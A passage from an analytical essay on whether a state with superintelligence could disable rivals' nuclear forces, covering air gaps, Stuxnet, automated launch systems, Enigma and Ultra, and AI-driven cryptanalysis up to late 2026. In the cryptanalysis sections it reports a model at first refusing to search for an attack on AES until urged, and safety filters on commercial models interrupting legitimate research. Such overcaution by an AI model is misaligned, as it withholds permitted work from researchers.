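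Military engineers protect the most sensitive computers with an air gap, meaning the computers have no connection to outside networks. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon says that states already do this to a significant degree and could do it much more rigorously. Parts of a nuclear command system still have to send and receive signals, and he suggests protecting those with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. This would make orders very hard to forge, provided the encryption software had no flaws. An attacker could still jam the signal, so a state also needs several ways to send the same order.

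An accident in October 2010 shows how such redundancy works. A fault at an air base in Wyoming cut launch crews off from 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The other 400 American land-based missiles were unaffected, and the Air Force said it could still have launched the 50 from an aircraft. To prevent that, an attacker would also have had to disable the aircraft's link to the missiles.

Spare channels help less if they share a weakness. Two radios from different factories may contain the same chip or run the same software, and an attacker who tampered with that chip or software before delivery could disable both. Isolated computers also need replacement parts and updates from outside, and the people who install them can make mistakes or take bribes. Engineers update isolated machines less often, so an old flaw may stay in place for years, and the first mover's access might last much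 longer than it would on an ordinary network.

The AISI tests provide little evidence about whether AI could exploit this, because in every test the model started with access to an office or industrial network much like those in its training data. A secret military system may use unfamiliar equipment, and an attacker without a copy would have little to practise on. Superintelligence might need less practice, but it would still have to obtain the system's design before it could examine it.

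### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers identified in 2010, got past the air gap at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. People probably carried it in on portable drives, perhaps without knowing. It made centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

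David Albright and his colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Iran replaced them within months. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka argued that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks. Others think Stuxnet slowed that growth, which is hard to rule out because nobody knows how fast capacity would have grown without the attacks.

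Stuxnet is good evidence that a capable state can get into an isolated system, even without advanced AI, but weaker evidence that a state could disable a nuclear arsenal. The Iranian centrifuges it targeted were all in one place and ran continuously, so the attackers could damage them gradually and try again if something failed. An attack on nuclear command would have to work against many different systems at the same moment, and the attacker would probably get only one attempt. Stuxnet was useful even though it damaged only a tenth of Iran's centrifuges, but disabling a tenth of Russia's missiles would achieve almost nothing.

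### Would a few hours be enough?

Fearon argues that a cyberattack could disable a rival's command system only temporarily. Engineers would restore the system or officers would find another way to send orders, so the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack or overthrow the rival's government. Damage to the weapons themselves might take much longer to repair, but he expects it would probably be temporary too.

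But an attacker with missiles ready to fire might need very little time. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive before leaders finished assessing the warning, and missiles launched from another continent take about half an hour. If a cyberattack stopped a state from launching for just one hour, the attacker could hit its silos, airfields, ports and garrisons before any weapons left them. A short disruption could remove the threat of launch on warning, which is one of the main protections for weapons in known locations.

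A cyberattack on command systems would do much less against weapons the attacker cannot find. A submarine that survives the first hour can still fire the next day, when its government may have restored contact. It may not even need that contact. Each British missile submarine, for example, carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British state. A cyberattack would therefore help a disarming strike, but it would do little to make up for being unable to track submarines.

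The leader ordering the strike would also have to trust that the cyberattack would work at the right minute. The attacker could test it on copies of the rival's equipment, but not on the real command system without risking discovery. A hidden program that has been silent for months may still be undetected, or the rival may have found it and left it in place as a trap. Fearon adds that when both sides have penetrated each other's systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work, which might make both more cautious. He accepts that a state able to find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its rival's systems would have a great advantage in conventional war, at least briefly, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

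### Delegating the decision to launch

A state that feared losing contact with its forces could let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib note that only the president can do so in the United States, so an assassination or a cyberattack that cut off the president could delay retaliation. Giving several commanders the same authority would make the deterrent harder to disable. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower gave some senior officers advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

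Delegating launch authority raises the chance of a launch the government never wanted. Suppose 20 commanders can each launch on their own, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so by mistake or without permission. The chance of at least one such launch is about 2 percent in a year and 18 percent over ten years. Delegating only during a crisis would reduce this risk, but a cyberattack might come before the government had declared one.

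The other possibility is automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it could check for signs of nuclear explosions and for lost contact with the high command. Officers in a protected bunker could then send launch orders to the surviving missiles. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more states might build a fully automatic version, perhaps one that would launch unless someone regularly sent a coded message to stop it.

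Such a system would deter an attacker from cutting communications, because losing contact would trigger a launch instead of preventing one. But an ordinary fault could also trigger a launch. If the missiles in Wyoming had been under such a system, with messages due every half hour, the 45-minute fault could have started a nuclear war. Also requiring evidence of nuclear explosions would make this less likely, but an intruder or a faulty sensor might supply false evidence.

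The United States committed in 2022 to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments. In 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, issued matching statements. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he would not call this an agreement, and that compliance would be hard to check because both countries keep their military use of AI secret. A government that feared losing its deterrent within minutes would have a strong reason to abandon its commitment.

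The first mover would therefore have to consider what its rivals believed about its cyber capabilities as well as what it could do. Revealing that it could cut their communications might frighten them into concessions, but it might also lead them to automate their missile launches. If it got into a rival's command network, it might gain more by leaving it running and secretly reading the messages.

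## Enigma: what a secret codebreaking lead achieved

Britain gained this kind of secret access to Germany's messages in the Second World War. German forces enciphered their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma, which they believed nobody could break. From 1941 Britain, later joined by the United States, read much of that traffic without the Germans finding out. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

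### How the codebreakers got in

Enigma looked like a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and a set of wired wheels called rotors, and lit up a substitute letter. At least one rotor turned with every keypress, which changed the substitutions. Someone with an identical machine and the same settings could reverse the process.

The German navy chose three rotors from a stock of eight, which allowed 336 orders. Each order had 17,576 starting positions, making about 5.9 million combinations. The plugboard multiplied that total by about 150 trillion, the number of ways its ten cables could join pairs of letters. Operators changed most of the settings every day. The Germans expected to lose a machine now and then, but they thought finding each day's settings would take an enemy too long to be useful.

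Polish codebreakers were the first to break Enigma. In 1932 the mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out how the rotors were wired, helped by operating instructions and lists of settings that a German spy had given to French intelligence, according to Virtual Bletchley Park. Poland passed its methods to Britain and France shortly before Germany invaded in 1939. At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman then designed a machine called the bombe. Codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as wording from a routine weather report. The bombe ran through the rotor positions and rejected those at which the guess led to a contradiction, such as one plugboard letter being joined to two others. It therefore did not have to try the trillions of plugboard arrangements one by one.

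To read the German navy's messages, the codebreakers needed captured documents as well as mathematics and machinery, Harry Hinsley said in a 1993 talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. In May 1941 the Royal Navy took an Enigma machine and its papers from the German submarine U-110. By June Bletchley was reading messages to and from German submarines (U-boats) with little delay. Bletchley's staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 in early 1944.

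### Steering convoys around the U-boats

Britain depended on convoys, groups of merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic under naval escort. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, spread them in long lines across the convoy routes. The first boat to sight a convoy radioed its position, and Dönitz sent others to join the attack. He directed the boats from shore, so he and his crews had to exchange many messages. By reading them, the Allies could work out where the lines were and route convoys around them.

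In an earlier lecture under the same title, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), Hinsley reported that U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to June 1941, but only 120,000 a month in the rest of the year. He cited an estimate that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships. Losses also fell because Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley credited Ultra with that move too, because it was helping Britain sink the ships that supplied German forces in North Africa.

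In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted an Enigma with a fourth rotor and settings of their own, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. This intelligence blackout contributed little to the heavy shipping losses of early 1942, because most of the U-boats were off the American coast, sinking ships that sailed alone past brightly lit shores, and had less need of orders from Dönitz. The blackout began to matter more in July, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes.

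The most useful figures come from the historian Jürgen Rohwer in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and colleagues, 1977). They show how many North Atlantic convoys the U-boats intercepted, which depended more on information than on how well a convoy could defend itself.

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat messages | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | With little or no delay | 4% |
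| September–December 1941 | With short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | None until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often without delay | 20% |

During the blackout an average of 24 U-boats patrolled these routes, only a few more than in late 1941, yet they intercepted nearly twice the share of convoys. In January 1943 the average rose to 40. If the share intercepted had risen in proportion, it would have reached about 57 percent, but it fell to 20 percent.

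However, other things changed besides Allied decryption. *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954), a US Navy study based on Dönitz's war diary, reports that the Allies kept to much the same routes for nearly six months in 1942. Dönitz could not understand why they made his job so easy. The Allies began to vary the routes around the new year, when the Germans also seem to have gone three weeks without useful decrypts of Allied messages. Ultra probably explains much of the difference between late 1942 and January 1943, but these figures cannot show how much.

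A decrypt also had to arrive quickly. Patrick Beesly, deputy head of the British navy's submarine tracking room, says a decrypt more than 48 hours old was often useful only as background, because the U-boats had moved. In the first five months of 1943 the delay varied from nothing to ten days.

### Aircraft, escorts and shipyards

By March 1943 there were so many U-boats in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer steer around them all. Keegan (2007) points out in *The Battle of the Atlantic* that some of the largest convoy battles of the war took place in months when Bletchley was often reading Enigma without delay. In the first 20 days of March, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Two months later Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic. Behrens gives both sides' losses in the North Atlantic.

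| Month in 1943 | Merchant ships sunk by U-boats | U-boats sunk |
|---|---|---|
| February | 36 | 10 |
| March | 48 | 6 |
| April | 20 | 10 |
| May | 19 | 34 |

Warships sank 27 of these 60 U-boats and aircraft sank 33. Long-range aircraft had begun to cover the middle of the ocean, where convoys had lacked air protection. The escorts had better radar and could locate a U-boat by taking bearings on its radio signals, without decrypting them. Hinsley thought that the Allied offensive would have been impossible without these improvements, and that Ultra made the victory complete. Rohwer ranked Ultra first among the causes.

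The following winter's figures support Hinsley's view of this phase. According to Behrens, a U-boat was 36 percent less able to find convoys than in the second half of 1942, but it sank ships at a rate 82 percent lower. Most of the fall in sinkings therefore came from what happened after a U-boat found its target, when escorts and aircraft mattered most. Ultra still helped the Allies send those escorts and aircraft to the right places, so its effect cannot be fully separated from theirs.

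Shipbuilding determined how many losses the Allies could withstand, but not how many convoys the U-boats found. By 1943, the Allies were building merchant ships much faster than U-boats could sink them.

### The price of secrecy

Whenever the Allies acted on a decrypt, they risked revealing that they could read Enigma. In the Mediterranean, British commanders could not attack a supply ship they knew about from Ultra until they had arranged for an aircraft or submarine to sight it and send a signal for the enemy to intercept. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25, and a large force of reconnaissance aircraft on Malta, when it had three.

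The Germans found events in the Atlantic harder to explain, because their U-boats were sighting fewer convoys even as the number of U-boats rose. British pilots told their German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could find a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. When German officers asked whether Enigma was safe, their cipher experts assured them that it was, and the officers blamed the radar.

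The Americans took bigger risks. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's Atlantic intelligence section, recalls in his paper in Beesly and colleagues that American forces once used Ultra to attack a U-boat tanker at a refuelling point in a remote part of the South Atlantic. They sank the tanker and two other U-boats. Their cover story rested on a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial radio bearing. The head of the British tracking room signalled "Too true to be good". The captain of a U-boat that escaped questioned whether German communications were secure, but his superiors trusted Enigma and did nothing.

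Secrecy also limited what Britain told its allies. Britain sent Moscow regular summaries of German plans but pretended they came from senior German officers by way of Switzerland. Winston Churchill wanted to share more, but the officials responsible for Ultra objected. Enigma messages showed that Germany was reading Soviet ciphers, so anything Moscow repeated by radio might get back to Berlin.

### Both sides were reading

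German naval codebreakers were meanwhile reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British and American navies used to direct convoys. In February 1943 both sides were decrypting orders about the same convoy, ON 166. The Germans discovered its position, and Dönitz placed a line of U-boats across its path. Bletchley read his order the next day, and the Allies turned the convoy south. The Germans then read a message that revealed its new direction, and Dönitz moved four more boats to block it. Bletchley decrypted that order too, but not in time. Over six days the Germans sank 15 ships and lost two U-boats.

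Only 6 to 10 percent of Germany's decrypts of Allied messages arrived early enough to be useful, according to Rohwer. Even so, Behrens found that U-boats were about twice as good at finding a convoy when their command had decrypted messages about it. He studied convoys that sailed between July 1942 and March 1944, leaving out the summer of 1943, and calculated that without this help the U-boats would have found 78 of them instead of 91. At an average of 2.56 ships sunk for each convoy found, they would have sunk 199 ships instead of 263. The decrypts may have led to the loss of closer to 100 Allied ships, because the war diary did not record every use of a decrypt.

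Although the Allies were reading German orders, they were slow to realise that the Germans were reading an Allied cipher. American analysts suspected it after Dönitz's sudden moves against convoy ON 166, but could not prove it until May, when they traced information in three German messages to particular Allied dispatches. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June. The US Navy's history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, explains that a careful enemy disguises its source, and that navies are reluctant to change a major cipher without proof because doing so is complicated and expensive.

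The Germans also had trouble telling whether their ciphers had been broken, and they never found proof. Breaking the other side's ciphers did surprisingly little to make either navy doubt its own. Germany nevertheless came close to ending the Allied advantage by accident. In 1942 it gave the Atlantic U-boats their own cipher settings, partly because the growing volume of messages made shared settings risky. This routine precaution contributed to a ten-month blackout for Allied codebreakers. Late in the war, Dönitz began using ciphers that were each meant for a single ship, which Bletchley could not break quickly enough. A state that used superintelligence to read a rival's messages could likewise lose access if the rival made an ordinary upgrade to its ciphers.

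### How much shorter was the war?

Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. Without it, he thought, German forces would have taken Egypt in 1942 and delayed the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. The U-boats would have regained their hold on the Atlantic, and the Allies could not have invaded France until 1946 at the earliest. By then they would have faced stronger coastal defences, more tanks and a massive bombardment of Britain with German flying bombs and rockets. He was sure that the Allies would still have won.

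The estimate of four more years of war depends on a long chain of hypothetical events and leaves out the atomic bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, only three months before the United States bombed Hiroshima. When an audience member raised this point, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have used the bomb on Germany but considered this too speculative to include. The United States had very few bombs at first, so using them might not have forced an immediate surrender. Still, for the war to last four more years, Germany would have had to hold out under atomic attack until 1949, or the Allies would have had to refrain from using the bomb.

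Other veterans and historians are more cautious. Rohwer, who served in the German navy, thinks that without Ultra the turning point in the Atlantic would have come months later, "perhaps many months", and that the Allies might have had to postpone the invasion of June 1944. Beesly also expected a later and more costly victory. John Ferris, the authorised historian of GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley, went further, saying in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* (2020) that "Bletchley is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". By contrast, HistoryNet quotes the military historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, who call the fight against the U-boats the only episode in which intelligence alone was decisive. A delay of months, or perhaps a year, is easier to defend than Hinsley's four years because it requires fewer guesses about what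 each side would have done.

### Knowing is not enough

Ferris's main objection is that intelligence cannot win a war without force, and the defence of Crete supports this. In May 1941 British decrypts revealed the full German plan to invade the island. The defenders inflicted heavy losses but were still defeated. At El Alamein the next year, Britain had both Ultra and about five times as many tanks and aircraft as its enemy, and Hinsley thought the numbers mattered more. A first mover would likewise gain most from codebreaking if it already had the forces to act on what it learned.

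Leaders usually trusted Ultra because they could compare each day's decrypts with what the enemy then did. Nobody can check a plan for a disarming first strike that way. Even with Ultra, leaders sometimes distrusted their intelligence staff. In July 1942 the head of the Royal Navy rejected his staff's correct judgement that the German battleship *Tirpitz* had not sailed to attack an Arctic convoy. He ordered the convoy to scatter, and U-boats and aircraft sank about two-thirds of its merchant ships.

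Codebreakers can also read only what the enemy transmits. In late 1944, when U-boats began to operate alone and sent fewer messages, the Allies learned much less about them. A modern missile submarine can receive orders without answering, so a first mover that read all its rival's radio traffic might still not know where the submarines were. Mobile launchers and command posts, which have more reason to transmit, would be more exposed.

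Germany also had no nuclear weapons. If Dönitz had discovered that the Allies were reading Enigma, he would have changed his ciphers and fought on. A nuclear-armed state that discovered a rival was reading its messages might fear that the rival was about to attack, and disperse its weapons or put them on alert. The first state to control superintelligence would also have to break modern encryption, which has no known weakness as useful as Enigma's.

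## Whether superintelligence could break modern encryption

One of Enigma's weaknesses was that it never enciphered a letter as itself, so codebreakers at Bletchley could rule out many of the places where a guessed phrase might fit. Modern encryption has no known weakness of that kind. The first state to control superintelligence would have to discover one, and its chances depend on which kind of encryption its rival uses.

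### Four kinds of encryption

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The usual method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which mixes the message with the key in 10 to 14 rounds. Cryptographers have attacked AES since the late 1990s without finding a method much faster than trying every key, and confidence in AES rests on those failed attempts. The sender and receiver need a safe way to share the key beforehand.

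Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly without sharing a key first. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. In RSA, the oldest widely used method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a typical 617-digit product. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit product, which would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different mathematical problem and use shorter keys. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show who wrote a message or a piece of software.

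A web browser first uses public-key methods to agree on a fresh symmetric key with the website, and AES then uses that key to encrypt everything else. An eavesdropper who could break the first step would get the key without having to attack AES.

Post-quantum encryption is public-key encryption built on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The main American standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The underlying problem is like solving linear equations in which each answer contains a small random error. No known method does this quickly, although the equations would be easy to solve without the errors. The standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys short and the arithmetic quick.

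Of the four, only the one-time pad has a complete proof of security. Its key is a string of random letters as long as the message, and it must never be reused. If a spy intercepts six scrambled letters, one possible key turns them into ATTACK and another, equally likely, turns them into DEFEND. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no amount of computing can show which is right. The proof assumes that people use the pad correctly. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued some pad pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read messages that helped expose the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs.

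### Trying every key

A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. Suppose an attacker could test 10³⁰ keys a second, roughly a billion times as many guesses as all the world's Bitcoin-mining computers make. Trying every key would take about 10⁴⁷ seconds, or on the order of 10³⁹ years, compared with the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years.

Better hardware would not close that gap. Omohundro (2014), in *The Whole Universe Can't Search 500 Bits*, cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second. Even if each operation tested a key, searching all 256-bit keys would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ years. A quantum computer could search them in about 2¹²⁸ steps, but at a billion steps a second that would still take 10²² years.

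Longer encryption keys are much harder to guess. At 10³⁰ guesses a second, an attacker could try every 128-bit key in about 11 years. Against a 256-bit key, even a superintelligence would need a mathematical shortcut, a flaw in the software or a stolen copy of the key.

### What nobody has proved

No theorem rules out a fast attack on RSA, lattice schemes or AES. Mathematicians have not even settled whether P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Most experts think P does not equal NP. If the two are equal, and someone found a practical method for solving such problems, every kind of encryption described here except the one-time pad would fail. Even a proof that they are not equal would not show that RSA is safe, because there could still be a fast way to factor large numbers.

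Geist's argument that some problems are too complex for any computer is therefore weaker evidence that encryption would hold than one might expect. Pebblebed, an investment firm, argues that computational hardness is the best technical guide to the limits of intelligence. The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that complexity theory mostly describes how fully general methods behave as problems grow without limit, which reveals little about what an AI could do in practice. A superintelligence could not solve a problem that is truly hard, but nobody knows whether the problems behind today's ciphers are that hard.

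Cryptographers instead have evidence from decades of failed attacks by people. This evidence is stronger for AES, which thousands of specialists have studied, than for newer schemes that only a few have examined closely. It is also a weaker guide to what a superintelligence could find than to what the next human expert could.

### Past surprises

In 2022, the Belgian researchers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that had reached the fourth round of the American standards competition. They recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. Experts had studied the approach behind SIKE for 11 years, and the theorem that helped to break it had been in print since 1997, in a branch of pure mathematics that few cryptographers knew. An AI with knowledge of every branch of mathematics might be especially good at connecting results from one field to problems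 in another.

In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, announced a quantum algorithm that would solve certain lattice problems efficiently. It did not apply to the new standards, but it suggested that they might also be vulnerable. Eight days later two other researchers independently found a mistake in the proof, which Chen could not repair, and he withdrew the claim. Nobody could have tested the algorithm by running it, because no quantum computer was large enough. A government that received such an algorithm from a superintelligence could not test it that way either until it had a quantum computer capable of carrying out the attack.

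Governments have also kept discoveries secret for years. In the 1970s IBM designed DES, the American encryption standard that AES later replaced. Its designers already knew about differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message affect the encrypted result. They made DES resistant to it and kept the technique secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Academics did not publish it until around 1990. British government mathematicians secretly invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, but their lead was short because American researchers reinvented it within about four years.

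### What AI had broken by late 2026

In March 2026, the review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* stated that language models could find flaws in cryptographic software but could not attack the underlying mathematics, a claim that was out of date within four months.

AI had also become much better at mathematics. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best score on an earlier version of the test was about 5 percent. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the unchecked results could contain errors. In December the US government's cybersecurity agency said that such abilities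 had "real implications" for encryption, according to ITWeb's *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*.

A model that can prove hard theorems will not necessarily be able to break ciphers, because a cipher such as AES may have no shortcut to find. Results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption, are better evidence of whether a model could do so.

| Target | What the AI attacked | Result |
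|---|---|---|
| HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme | A small version made for testing attacks | A working private key in about four hours |
| AES-128 | 7 of its 10 rounds | 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but still impractical |
| Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard | 6 rounds, whereas SHA-3 has 24 | Two messages with the same digital fingerprint |
| SpoC, a losing candidate for a US standard | The full design | Recovery of the secret key |
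| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | The underlying problems, at sizes far larger than anyone uses | A theoretical quantum attack |

None of these attacks works against the encryption people use today. HAWK came closest to being deployed. Human experts had reviewed it for more than two years before Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. The attack exploited a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had noticed. The researcher supervising the model was not a lattice specialist.

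*Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work needed to break HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 10 million years. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the attack nevertheless led HAWK's designers to withdraw it from the American standards process.

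AES held up much better. The same model at first refused to look for an attack on it and made progress only after a researcher urged it to try new ideas. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson calls the result no threat to AES and considers the model's failure to find a stronger attack perhaps more significant than the attack it did find. Each extra round makes AES much harder to break. The best known attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps against five rounds, 2⁴⁰ against six and 2¹⁰⁰ against seven, according to *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026). The 256-bit version of AES has 14 rounds.

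Fluri and colleagues tested five AI models on 191 cryptographic tasks. The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 designs that people already knew how to break in practice. They also broke 14 of the other 142 at full strength. Ten of those attacks exploited programming mistakes in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only two, including the attack on SpoC, exploited a real flaw in the design. The models usually reached the time limit while they still had approaches left to try. With sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 also carried out the published attack on SIKE.

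Exploiting programming mistakes is also an easier way into real systems than breaking the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that Mythos Preview had already found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that many programs use to encrypt data. The design that connects the mathematics to the code can also be flawed. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find eight published designs that failed even though the hard problems beneath them remained unsolved. A superintelligence might therefore read much encrypted traffic without breaking AES or RSA, although software makers could repair each flaw once they knew about it.

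*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Tsinghua University in China, reported 13 practical results against weakened versions of Keccak and AES, one of which solved a public challenge that had stood for 15 years. The AI models cost under $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks. The team used both open-weight Chinese models and American ones, and found the open-weight models more reliable because safety filters on commercial models kept interrupting the work. An American first mover therefore could not assume that it alone would find new attacks, at least until its AI was far ahead of publicly available models.

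### The lattice result of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than any in use. At real key sizes it is far slower than known attacks, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

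An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. As a simplified example, suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes n¹⁰⁰. At size 256, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2⁸⁰⁰, so the new one is slower. At size 2,048, the old attack needs 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps and the new one needs 2¹¹⁰⁰, so the new one is faster, but neither could finish in a practical amount of time.

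The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, examined the papers. It estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, says the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers the size of the Earth or larger. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published its main claims in Lean. This makes a hidden error like Chen's less likely.

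The result still matters, because it surprised specialists and the review group expects others to improve on it soon. Anthropic said it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, though its other three papers gave it more confidence in unstructured ones, which are slower to use. The review group asked for additional standards based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

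SIKE, HAWK and structured lattices each have extra mathematical structure that makes the scheme practical, and in each case an attacker found a way to exploit it. Public-key encryption always needs some structure because the public and private keys have to be related, whereas AES needs much less. A superintelligence is therefore more likely to break some form of public-key encryption than AES, and breaking the public-key step is enough to read most internet traffic.

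### The discoveries nobody has published

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, but it did not name the systems. The NSA and two other agencies added that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Eight technology companies then urged organisations to move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed on something that was "a big deal", as quoted in Reuters' *US tech companies tell organizations to migrate to advanced encryption*.

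The companies advise everyone to move to lattice-based cryptography, so the undisclosed discoveries probably concern older methods such as RSA or elliptic curves, though this is only an inference. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer in Paris, told Bloomberg that someone seemed to have a significant practical ability to weaken today's encryption, which need not mean they can break it outright (Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge*).

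If the NSA's account is right, the United States already has a small, secret lead in codebreaking, much as it had with differential cryptanalysis. This time, though, it has publicly advised everyone, including its rivals, to change their encryption. A government that trusts RSA today does so against that advice, unlike the German officers who trusted Enigma on the advice of their experts.

### Quantum computers

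In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can represent combinations of 0 and 1. Current qubits make frequent errors.

In May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million error-prone qubits could factor a 2,048-bit (617-digit) RSA number in under a week. IBM's Condor, a leading processor at the time, had just over 1,100 qubits, according to Bhushan's *Quantum Threat to Bitcoin?*, which gives Gidney's 2019 estimate as 20 million qubits and eight hours.

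The twentyfold reduction in Gidney's estimate came from better methods worked out on paper. Superintelligence could plausibly find more reductions of this kind, perhaps very quickly. It would still need a working quantum computer, and building one takes specialised factories and years of physical experiments. Breaking RSA would therefore face some of the delays that hold back satellites and submarines, unless AI finds a fast method that runs on ordinary computers.

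### Changing the locks

The United States published its main post-quantum standards in 2024. Adoption has been fastest where a few large companies control the software. Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025) reports that more than 35 percent of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption that year. However, the company was only beginning a major push to replace digital signatures. One obstacle is size, since agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM, one of the new standards, compared with 64 bytes with elliptic curves.

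Most organisations will take longer. American and British officials want them to finish by the start of 2031. The European Union's targets run from 2030 to 2035, according to ITPro's *What will the Quantum-Safe 360 Alliance mean for your business*. Past changes suggest that some organisations will miss these dates. The move from Triple DES, a strengthened form of DES, to AES took 23 years, according to an American government paper cited by Qryptonic (2025), which sells help with such changes.

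For the transition, the review group recommends "hybrid" encryption, which combines schemes built on different mathematics. If the sender combines the schemes' keys properly, an attacker has to break both. Suppose a superintelligence had a 30 percent chance of breaking elliptic curves and a 20 percent chance of breaking structured lattices. If those chances were independent, it would have a 6 percent chance of breaking the combination. But the chances may not be independent, since an AI good enough to break one scheme would probably be better than expected at breaking the other.

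### Why old messages stay exposed

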